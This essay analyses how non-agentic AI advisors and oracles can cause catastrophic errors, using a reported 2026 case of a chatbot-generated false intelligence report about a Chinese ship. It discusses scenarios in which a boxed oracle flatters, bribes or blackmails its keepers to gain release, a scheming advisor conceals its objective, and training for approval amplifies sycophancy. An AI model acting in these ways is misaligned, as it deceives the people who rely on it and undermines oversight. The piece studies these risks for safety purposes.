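# Catastrophic error from AI advisors and oracles that seek no power

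## AI systems that advise but do not act

An AI advisor is an AI system that affects the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. In the spring of 2026, for example, the US military made plans to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report prepared with AI falsely described its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme, as Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The term "advisor" describes a role more than a kind of machine, so a language model that drafts an analyst's briefing stops being an advisor once a programmer lets it run commands on a server.

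An oracle is an AI system built only to answer questions. Writers have mostly used the term for very capable systems, often ones far beyond human ability. Every oracle is an advisor, but most advisors in use today are general-purpose chatbots that nobody designed as oracles. A catastrophic error occurs when people act on a wrong answer and the matter is so large, or the error takes so long to show, that correction comes too late. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and even if the AI has no intentions at all.

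Most of the early arguments for building AI advisors were based on the fear that an AI would take power for itself. The resulting designs are much better at preventing that than at preventing mistakes.

### Power-seeking, and an argument that passes the advisor by

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence as a means to the system's own goals. An AI may seek power even if nobody designed it to. Whatever its final goal, it can usually achieve more of that goal with more money, computing capacity and open options, and it achieves nothing if someone switches it off. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are therefore useful steps towards almost any goal, and a capable planner may discover them without instruction. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012, arguing that certain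 intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, built the worry into an argument with six premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, labels them as follows. By 2070:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are both powerful and agentic, meaning that they plan and act in pursuit of goals.
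2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: building aligned systems of this kind, ones whose goals suit us, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity has lost its power altogether.
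6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument does not apply to an advisor that has no goals. Its premises Possibility, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty all concern agentic systems, so they may well be true of other machines without being true of this one. Power-Seeking is false of the advisor, which has no goal that power could serve. Disempowerment then fails too, because it concerns the growth of that same power-seeking. Only Catastrophe is unaffected, because it is a judgement about how bad a loss of human control would be. But the argument describes only one way for things to go terribly wrong, and it does not cover catastrophes caused by people trusting an advisor's mistake.

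Thorstad doubts that the argument succeeds even against agents. An agent that would benefit from power will not necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue it regardless of the harm to others. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The argument needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad also put a well-known thought experiment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, asking whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its behaviour when running a laboratory. However the dispute is resolved, the probability that an advisor is wrong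 about something stays the same.

### From the boxed oracle to Scientist AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle as a way to use a superintelligent system without letting it act freely. They worried that such a system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Their oracle acts on the world only by answering questions, and they reviewed methods by which its keepers might control it. Confinement prevents direct action but leaves the system's goals intact, and the system can still influence people through its answers. A clever enough oracle with aims of its own could flatter, bribe or blackmail its keepers into giving it more freedom, or choose answers whose effects eventually led to its release. Much of the later work on oracles has aimed at reducing these remaining risks.

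The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* had already raised a less dramatic difficulty, which is that people who use an oracle apply powers no human could have invented to merely human strategies. An oracle could answer a question correctly, exactly as put, but it might not consider what will follow from its answer or warn the questioner about losing something they value.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it was a mistake to picture AI as an agent in a box. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 assessment of a research group working on AI risk, he proposed "tool AI", software that works out options and displays them without having a goal of its own. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent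 as one line of a program. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool prints a summary of the recommended action, its likely intermediate effects and the alternatives that also scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool by leaving the execution out.

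Karnofsky argued that a tool would remove the danger of manipulation because it has no motive to trick anyone. Karnofsky granted in passing that a tool may still misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. With Google Maps this matters little, because a driver given a bad route sees the traffic and turns round. Elsewhere in the same essay, Karnofsky warned that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and that an AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that emerges only after the AI has changed its surroundings a great deal. That warning was about autonomous agents, but it applies just as well to a tool whose top-ranked plan people carry out on a large scale before any feedback arrives.

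Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute under review, replied that the word "tool" is reassuring but doesn't specify a design. The proposal relied on four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world, one to search for plans and one to explain the result. The explaining part worried Yudkowsky most, because something has to determine which explanation the user sees. If the program picks explanations for the good outcomes they produce, it may choose a useful falsehood over the truth. Picking them for leaving the user with accurate beliefs causes other problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also objected that users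 may be unable to check the machine's advice. If it prints a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer, the user can ask why, but no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

The complaint about explanations applies only to a system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool, as described, does not do. The complaint about verification is broader and covers any system that knows more than its user, however it was built. Today's chatbots combine features of the systems the two men had in mind. People use them as Karnofsky imagined, reading suggestions and deciding whether to follow them, but developers commonly train them with human feedback, which rewards answers that evaluators prefer and so selects answers for their effect on the reader.

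The most detailed of the three proposals starts from this last point. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and takes no actions to please or imitate people. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to account for the data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities drawn from those theories. The design aims to remove the danger of agency itself, and with it the familiar ways an agent's goals go wrong: the system exploits a loosely specified goal, learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it afterwards, or takes control of the mechanism that gives it rewards.

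A follow-up, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a formal argument. The pipeline they describe works in this order:

- It rewrites the training material so that most sources become records of the form "this author asserted X at this date". Whether X is true becomes a separate, unobserved question. Lies and ambitions in human text then serve as evidence about their authors, and the system has less reason to copy them.
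- It trains a "Predictor" to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to a statement given a starting set of beliefs and all the data.
- At no point does training reward a prediction for what happened after somebody used it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance, and they call the resulting Predictor disinterested, since it has no stake in how things turn out.
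- At the point of use, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much harm releasing an answer would probably cause, compared with withholding it. Above a set threshold the system gives no prediction.

The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with about the same training error, and C measures how far training can raise that share by accident. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny. To cause the harms they have in mind, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way, or by a very large margin, and stray errors rarely follow such a pattern. They expect C to be small because no training signal favours dangerous Predictors. Both expectations rest on argument rather than measurements of a working system, and the rewriting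 step so far exists only as a list of requirements.

Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover misuse or harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and these exclusions are the main concern here. They define an honest Predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right and no preference about outcomes biases its answers. Such a Predictor can still be mistaken because it has too little data or bad starting beliefs. The 2025 proposal promised a system that becomes safer and more accurate as computing power grows. By the later paper's own account, extra computation brings the Predictor closer to the conclusion an ideal reasoner would draw from the available data. It does not bring that conclusion closer to the truth. Perhaps for this reason, *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component among several, useful for anticipating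 risk, and surrounds it with independent verification and operational controls.

### Whether an oracle is an agent after all

A sceptic may object that there is no real line between advising and acting. Textbooks define an agent as something that receives observations and chooses actions, which alter what it observes next. An oracle that answers a single question before its operators erase it hardly fits that definition, but one that answers millions of questions over several years fits it well. The questions are its observations, its text answers are its actions, and those answers help shape the world that later questions come from.

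About influence the sceptic is right, since any advisor that people heed changes things. Influence is not yet steering, however, and Bengio and colleagues have a small example that separates the two. A number z moves one step to the right or left at each tick. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as the announcement lies between one quarter and three quarters. Write b(z) for the announced chance minus one half, which is the push to the right at position z. Nothing in the past favours right over left, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat mirror images alike:

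b(−z) = −b(z)

A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot push the number when it is at zero. Steering the number towards +5 from every starting point would require a push at zero, so no such Predictor can do it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards zero, because that pattern of pushes is symmetric around zero. They also leave open how much protection remains where the world has fewer symmetries. The requirement applies to the training process, not to every Predictor it produces, so a Predictor with lopsided errors can push the number to one side without any human or machine intending it.

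The distinction between advising and acting partly survives, as a matter of degree that depends on whether training selects answers for their effects and whether the system carries anything over from one question to the next. The theoretical Predictor keeps no state between queries. A commercial assistant that remembers its user, and whose developer retrains it on users' ratings, is much closer to the sceptic's agent. The human reader also makes a difference, because they can decline to act on an advisor's answer, while a system that executes its own plans provides no such pause.

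### Four explanations of one bad outcome

An agriculture ministry might ask an AI advisor whether it can safely release an engineered fungus across the whole country to control a crop pest. If the advisor wrongly says yes and the ministry acts on that answer, the fungus could kill most of the wild bees within two summers.

The advisor may have made an honest error. Nobody had tested the fungus on those species, the available studies suggested it was safe, and anyone reasoning carefully from the same evidence would have given the same answer.

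Alternatively, training for approval may have caused the error. In that case, the system learned from evaluators who liked clear and welcome answers, the ministry's wording showed which answer it hoped for, and the system gave a firmer and more agreeable reply than the evidence justified. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and it involves no plan on the system's part. The system may even represent the relevant warning internally but fail to express it. Getting a model to report what it internally represents is called eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves.

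In deliberate deception, by contrast, the system answers yes knowing that the answer is false, because the bees' deaths further an objective that it conceals. Covert, strategic conduct of this kind is usually called scheming.

In a case of misuse, the advisor makes no mistake. Someone asks which fungus would kill the most bees, receives a correct answer and releases that fungus.

Catastrophic error here covers both honest error and error caused by training for approval. In practice, both are hard to distinguish from deception, because a false "yes" looks the same whichever of the three produced it, and the same training can encourage both flattery and concealment. A deceptive advisor can behave well whenever it expects a test, but a mistaken one does not hide its mistake, so even a fairly simple test may find it if someone thinks of the right one and runs it in time. The two kinds of error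 also need different remedies. Field trials on bees would probably have corrected the honest advisor, but they would have done less for the approval-trained one if its evaluators still preferred good news.

### What people ask advisors

Strategic advice concerns what to do when other people will respond, such as whether the other side would negotiate or open fire if we blockaded a port. Demand for such advice is growing. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that officials across the US military and intelligence agencies want AI in nearly every part of their work, from sifting raw intelligence to choosing targets. A question like the one about the port can be tested only once, and nobody learns what would have happened under the alternative.

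Scientific advice concerns how nature works, such as whether a heart drug will slow dementia and whether healthy people can take it safely for twenty years. AI systems already look for new uses for old drugs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list tournaments in which teams of AI agents pit hypotheses about such uses against one another, and they expect this kind of work to become cheap and widely available. Experiments can in principle answer both questions about the heart drug, though testing its safety over twenty years would take that long.

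Alignment-research advice concerns AI systems themselves, such as whether a training method will leave the next, more capable model free of hidden objectives. Both camps that favoured harmless advisors expected them to be used this way. Karnofsky thought a tool AI would be so helpful with the problem of safe goals that it might make earlier work on the subject moot. Bengio and colleagues list helping to build superintelligent systems more safely as one of three main uses for a Scientist AI. If the advisor is wrong, people may rely on its advice to build a system with goals and access to the outside world, even if the advisor has neither.

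## How a wrong answer becomes a disaster, and where limits on power help

A wrong answer from an AI advisor does no harm until somebody relies on it, and most wrong answers do little harm even then. A bad recipe spoils one dinner. Before an error becomes a catastrophe, five conditions must hold:

1. The answer is wrong.
2. Nobody notices the error in time.
3. Someone acts on the answer.
4. The harm that follows is very large.
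5. Nobody can undo the harm.

All five conditions hold in the example of the engineered fungus. The advisor wrongly calls the fungus safe, the ministry's reviewers miss the mistake, the ministry releases the fungus across the country, most of the wild bees die, and nobody can recover the spores. If any one condition had not held, the outcome would have been much milder. If the ministry had tried the fungus on one small island first, few bees would have died. If the fungus could live only on a nutrient that a factory supplied each year, the ministry could have stopped it by closing the factory.

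### The arithmetic of the chain

Because all five conditions must hold together, their probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(error) × P(miss | error) × P(action | miss) × P(large harm | action) × P(no remedy | large harm)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(miss | error) is the probability that reviewers miss an error given that there is one.

Suppose an organisation puts 1,000 questions to an advisor over several years. All of them are grave, so that acting on a wrong answer would do large and permanent harm, and the last two probabilities equal one. Suppose also that 2% of the answers are wrong, that reviewers miss 10% of the wrong ones, and that the organisation acts on half of those its reviewers miss. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly careful organisation with a good advisor. The chance of catastrophe in a single decision is then

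0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001

or 0.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

So the careful organisation is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe.

The formula also shows roughly how much the advisor or its reviewers would have to improve. If reviewers missed 1% of errors instead of 10%, the chance of a disaster over 1,000 decisions would fall from 63% to about 10%. Cutting the advisor's error rate from 2% to 0.2% would have the same effect. To bring the chance below 1%, the organisation would need both improvements, which together would make each decision a hundred times less risky.

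A large government that gives its whole staff an AI advisor could use it for a thousand decisions of this gravity. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that a memo announcing the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, at every level of secrecy. Nearly all their questions will be trivial, but if one in 3,000 of these people asks one grave question a year, that makes 1,000 grave questions a year.

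### What the assumption of independence hides

Decisions are independent when the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the next. Decisions based on AI advice are often not independent, because copies of a model have the same training. If one copy answers a question wrongly, the others probably will too.

In the extreme case, 1,000 ministries ask the same model the same question, and their reviewers and leaders all react alike, so either every ministry fails or none does. The chance of any catastrophe drops from 63% to 0.1%, but the 0.1% is now the chance of 1,000 catastrophes at once. The expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases. If the ministries instead fell into 100 groups of ten, with the members of each group succeeding or failing together, the chance of any catastrophe would be about 10%, and each group's failure would bring ten catastrophes.

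The concentrated version is usually worse, because recovery depends on somebody having escaped the harm. A country that has lost its wild bees can bring in new colonies from its neighbours, but not if the same advice has killed their bees too. Shared errors therefore affect the fifth condition as well as the first, because a loss that one country could repair becomes permanent when it happens everywhere.

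The arithmetic can also mislead within a single decision, if someone fills in the formula with average rates. An organisation might learn that its reviewers miss 10% of errors by planting mistakes for them to find. Planted mistakes tend to be easier to spot than the ones a good advisor actually makes, which are plausible and often rest on the same sources a reviewer would consult. Alarming answers bring a further problem. Leaders are more likely to act on them, and to act before anyone has had time to look closely. If reviewers miss half of the errors in alarming answers, and leaders act on 90% of those, the risk per decision becomes

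0.02 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.009

The advisor is still wrong only 2% of the time, but each decision is now nine times as likely to end in catastrophe. At that rate, 1,000 independent decisions would almost certainly include at least one catastrophe.

Finally, how carefully people check a machine's answers changes over time. A scare in the third decision may lead to better checks on the remaining 997. A long stretch without trouble can make checks worse, because reviewers who have seen a machine succeed many times tend to stop questioning it, which is known as automation bias. The 63% figure therefore shows how fast small risks accumulate, but it is of little use as a forecast. A forecast would need miss rates for the particular kind of question and a rough estimate of how many decisions depend on the same model or data.

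### The Chinese ship

The false intelligence report that Lillis and Cohen described for CNN on 18 September 2026 passed through most of the steps in this chain. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at a US special operations command during the war with Iran asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

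The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Schuler remarks that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence report. Readers would have had little reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot.

The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off. Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

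The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. It is also not clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though the difference may be small. A former senior US official quoted in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) describes the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". No public account explains why the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented the claim, misread a real document, or matched the ship to the wrong document.

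### Who stands behind the story

CNN's account relies entirely on unnamed sources. The extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how many of them support each part. Four people familiar with the episode described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. The story's two most striking phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from one person.

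Many outlets ran the story over the next few days, but they were retelling CNN's version, so their number doesn't strengthen the evidence. Some also changed the story. The Jerusalem Post says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN says the analyst wrote the report and officials made the discovery. The difference matters because it determines whether the safeguard that worked was an author reconsidering their own report or a reviewer checking someone else's. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage, but gives no source.

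The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. It did not respond to CNN before publication, and neither did US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command to which the story traces the intelligence. Later that day a defence official told other journalists that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). The official added that the department remained committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence and to the responsible use of new technology. China had not commented when Europa Press published.

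Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their concern carries some weight because they hold leading positions on the committees that oversee intelligence, the armed forces and defence spending. But their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to "a public report" of the aborted operation, so it does not independently confirm the press account.

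The same letter mentions public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS points out that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. If the reports about Minab are correct, nobody caught the bad data before the strike, and the ship case had the luckier outcome.

CNN's outline is probably right. Four people agree on it, and an official chose not to call it false when given the chance. The official's silence is weak evidence, though, because the Pentagon's policy of not commenting on intelligence reports would apply even if the story were false.

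### Where the chain broke

The ship case began with a wrong answer, and none of the accounts mentions any check at that stage. The analyst was apparently asking about material the command already had, so a colleague could have checked the chatbot's conclusion against the intelligence on the manifest before anyone else saw it.

The analyst then missed the error, as did the people who received the report and those who planned the interception. The second use of AI made the error harder for recipients and planners to notice, because it replaced the signs of a chatbot's work with the layout that officers associate with a trained analyst's judgement. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports a warning from CNN's sources that pressure to produce intelligence faster makes this kind of oversight more likely.

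The officials' late examination was the check that worked, but nobody has reported what prompted it. If the command examines the basis of every intelligence report before it boards a foreign ship, the system had a dependable last check, though an uncomfortably late one. If one officer happened to find the claim odd, another officer might not notice the next false report. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Errors become news only after somebody finds them, so the public cannot tell from this one catch how many others went unnoticed.

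The third condition, action, was partly met. In the formula an organisation either acts or does not, but a military operation proceeds in steps, each with its own risk. An aircraft sent towards a foreign ship in wartime can cause an incident before anyone boards. Preparation also makes an operation more awkward to stop. The officials had to tell people who were already armed and airborne that the reason for their mission was false.

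CNN's reporters thought the planned boarding in 2026 could have spiralled into armed conflict between the United States and China, but it could also have ended in embarrassment. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of standoff, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and the affair remained a diplomatic quarrel. The 2026 boarding was more dangerous because it would have happened at sea, by force and in the middle of a war, but the probability that it would have led to war with China or other very large harm was likely still well below one.

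Whether anyone could have undone the damage depends on the same unknown. A boarding party that finds ordinary cargo can leave, and its government can apologise and pay compensation. An apology does much less if sailors on either side have died, and once two nuclear powers start retaliating against each other, neither can return to the situation before the first shot.

### Six limits on power, applied to the ship

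Power-limiting measures are safeguards that restrict what an AI can do or acquire. Examples include the off switch, corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down), and hardened infrastructure, such as networks, laboratories and weapons controls that resist human or machine intruders. The table shows whether introducing or strengthening each of six such measures would have kept the US military from preparing to board the ship.

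| Measure | Would it have changed the case? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and corrigibility | No | The chatbot had already given its answer. Switching it off would not have recalled the report. |
| Containment | No | The chatbot could affect the ship only through an analyst who believed it, and containment leaves that route open. |
| Caps on resources and permissions | Probably not | Misidentifying cargo takes no money or control of equipment. Less access to intelligence might have changed the answer, for better or worse. |
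| Monitoring for scheming | No, on present evidence | This monitoring looks for a hidden objective, and nobody has reported one. |
| Hardened infrastructure | No | Nobody broke into anything. The people preparing the boarding had authority over the aircraft and weapons they used. |
| A required human decision | It helped, but was already in place | People made every decision. That left time for a check, but did not ensure that anyone would make one. |

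Whether a cap helps depends on what the organisation limits. A cap on computing power would not have helped here and might have made the chatbot less accurate. Restricting what it could read might have helped or made things worse. Without the signals intelligence, the chatbot might have had no basis for its alarming conclusion, but it might also have lost the one document that contradicted it. Each organisation has to weigh this for itself, because access that would make a disloyal system more dangerous often makes a loyal one more reliable.

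Limiting where the answer could go would have been more promising. The command could have barred AI-written text from its standard report format, or required a label on the first line saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Readers would then have known what to question. But such a rule limits how analysts present information, not the AI's power. As Schuler notes, the Pentagon already has principles requiring military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the closest to a limit on power, but "traceable" is the principle that would have helped with the ship, if anyone had applied it to the report as well as the software. CNN's reporting suggests that no one did so consistently, since different organisations use different tools and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

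The "no" for scheming is provisional, because an AI that secretly wanted a war would have had good reason to invent this cargo. In that case, monitoring might have been the only measure in the table that had a chance of revealing why the answer was false. Monitoring could also have caught an honest error by accident, since a monitor that reads a chatbot's reasoning might notice that nothing in it supports the conclusion. But a developer who wanted an ordinary check on accuracy would do better to design for it.

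The requirement that a human make the decision is the hardest of the six to judge. It gave officials time to find the mistake, and without it the outcome might have been very different. But everyone who missed the mistake had also met this requirement. A commander can meet it by approving an operation after reading only the title of an intelligence report. Ornedo reports that one of CNN's sources said the use of AI in targeting was increasing with "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

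Official policy has meanwhile encouraged faster decisions. The January strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. There is a good reason for this, since an enemy who decides faster may strike first, and American officials worry about that in a possible war with China. In the ship case, though, the delay between the report and the boarding was the only protection left, so a faster process would have needed an earlier check to be equally safe.

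### Whether limits on power do nothing

Power-limiting measures do have some effect on error, despite the many noes in the table. The table covers only what would have happened if the military had added more of each measure. We can also consider what would have happened without the measures it already had.

If the command had connected its chatbot to the systems that direct aircraft and boarding teams, with permission to act on urgent threats, the same mistake about the same cargo would have left officials with no report to examine and no time to examine one. The first person to learn of the error might have been a sailor standing in the ship's hold. In the actual case, separating advice from action gave someone a chance to find the mistake, though it did not prevent it. The case is therefore partly a success for containment and human control, which is easy to overlook because both were so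 ordinary that no one thought of them as AI safeguards.

An off switch lets people stop bad advice once they discover that it is bad, which is especially useful when the same advice goes out repeatedly. Suppose a health service lets an advisor set the dose of a new drug for 50 patients a week, and the dose is too high. After four weeks, doctors notice kidney damage and withdraw the advisor. By then 200 patients have received the wrong dose, instead of the 2,600 who would have received it over a full year.

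This works because the damage appears quickly and the patients arrive one after another. If the kidneys took ten years to fail, the health service would have treated 26,000 people before anyone had a reason to switch the advisor off. The fungus is released only once, so withdrawing the advisor afterwards would not save any bees. An off switch can only shorten the time between discovering an error and ending the harm, and the errors that matter most here do their damage before anyone discovers them.

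Even in the favourable case, switching off the advisor leaves its earlier answers in patients' records, staff guidelines and other people's reports. To withdraw them, the health service needs a list of every decision that relied on the advisor, and it must have started that list before anything went wrong. It must also be able to set doses without the advisor. A hospital that has lost the staff who knew how to do this cannot safely switch the advisor off.

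Limits can also reduce the size of the harm if organisations apply them to the action instead of the machine. The ministry could have let its advisor recommend anything and still capped the first release at one island. The military could have asked to inspect the ship in port before sending an armed team to board it. These limits restrict what people may do based on an unconfirmed answer, and they work equally well when the bad advice comes from a person.

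Limits on the AI address some dangers much more directly. Schuler mentions that, a week before the ship story appeared, the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using its Claude models to gather targeting material on US naval forces. The answers in that case were a problem because they were useful. When a correct answer does the damage, refusing access prevents it without anyone having to find a mistake first. Limits also work directly against an AI that tries to gain power for itself.

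Limits on an AI's power mostly give people time to deal with a wrong answer. If people must approve an action, they have time to check the advice first, and if they can switch the advisor off, fewer people are harmed after the error is discovered. The limits don't make answers more likely to be right or show which ones are wrong, so the time protects people only if someone uses it to look for the error and can recognise it. The limits provide almost no protection when people who don't check the advice make a single decision whose harm would be large, slow to appear and permanent.

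An agreement between governments to keep humans in control would have the same weakness. The United States and China discussed human control of military decisions in November 2026, and a rule requiring it would be worth having because it would forbid a machine to open fire on its own. But the Americans who prepared to board the Chinese ship would have complied with it fully, since people questioned the chatbot, sent out the report and ordered the aircraft to take off. To guard against a second such case, the two governments would need to agree on a more specific rule, such as one requiring an officer who did not write the report to trace its decisive claim back to evidence that no AI produced.

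## Putting the question to an AI advisor

People who consult an AI advisor can prevent some errors by wording their questions carefully. An advisor may leave out a harm that nobody asked about, or give the answer its user seems to want. A forecast can also change the event it predicts, so even an accurate one can do damage.

### Harm that nobody asked about

The essay *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* imagines someone asking a language model for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, its owner publishes the plans, and the world gets cheap, clean power. Then people discover that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. Everything in the model's answer was true, and the model would have confirmed this danger if anyone had asked. By now people have copied the plans all over the world, so nobody can withdraw them.

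The essay concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. People consult a powerful advisor about matters too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask. Users have to remember a danger every time, but a designer can deal with it once, as the makers of some table saws did by adding a blade that stops when it touches skin.

One reader of the essay objected that knives aren't safe in everyone's hands either, and that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous tools. But people could learn from those accidents because most of them survived, which helps little if the first accident is a catastrophe. Another reader called the scenario a case of misuse. That is a fair description of what the bomb builders did, but the person who published the plans was using the advisor honestly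 and got an incomplete answer.

A more ordinary plan shows how a better question can help. Suppose an agriculture ministry asks its advisor for the cheapest way to raise the national wheat harvest by 20% within three years. The advisor recommends subsidising a single high-yielding variety for every farm and correctly estimates the cost and yield. Before deciding, the ministry makes three more requests.

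| Request | What the answer adds | What the ministry changes |
|---|---|---|
| List the other consequences over one, five and twenty years, and mark those we could not undo. | Every field will have the same resistance to rust, a fungal disease. One new strain could destroy most of a harvest, and by then few farmers will have seed of the older varieties. | It stores the old seed and pays some farmers to keep growing it. |
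| List what must be true for the plan to work, and what nobody has tested. | The plan assumes that the resistance will last. The field trials covered only two seasons. | It tests the variety against new strains of rust every year. |
| Make the strongest case against the plan that an expert opponent could make. | Five varieties with different kinds of resistance would raise the harvest by 16%. The last four points cost the country its protection against famine. | It plants all five and lets none cover more than a quarter of the land. |

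The ministry gives up a fifth of the extra wheat, and in return a strain that defeats one variety can no longer destroy most of the crop. This case is invented, but the danger is real. In 1970 a leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the hybrids in the fields shared an inherited weakness to it.

The same advisor wrote the first plan and the criticism of it. It had left rust out of the plan because rust had no bearing on the cheapest way to reach 20% in three years. With the extra requests, a complete answer has to cover more, but the advisor can still be wrong about consequences. It can also argue against any plan, including a good one, so the ministry should look for claims that somebody can check, such as the length of the field trials. If the advisor lists forty consequences, the ministry can ask for them in order of size, with the irreversible ones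 first.

The people consulting the advisor could also ask it which questions they have forgotten to ask. This helps with dangers that they all overlooked. It helps less if the advisor replies that a design for a fusion generator cannot be turned into a bomb and gives reasons that none of them can follow.

### Answers that please the asker

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a small example of how an opinion in the question can change a model's answer. The user asked whether someone who leaves no tip when picking up food is in the wrong. The model answered no in 14 of 15 samples when the user gave no opinion. When the user added that they thought the person was in the wrong, but gave no new facts, it answered yes in 4 of 5.

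Training on human approval is one cause of this sycophancy. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a score, and developers then adjust the advisor so that high-scoring answers become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to an existing tendency to agree. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

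new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user holds a false belief, the untrained model endorses it in 40% of its answers, and endorsements earn one point more than corrections. With β = 1, the share of endorsements becomes

(0.4 × e) / (0.4 × e + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

With β = 2 it reaches 83%. If corrections earned the extra point instead, the same pressure would make endorsements rarer. If the model never endorsed the belief, training would have no endorsements to amplify.

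The direction therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and a user can't tell whether their own question is one of these.

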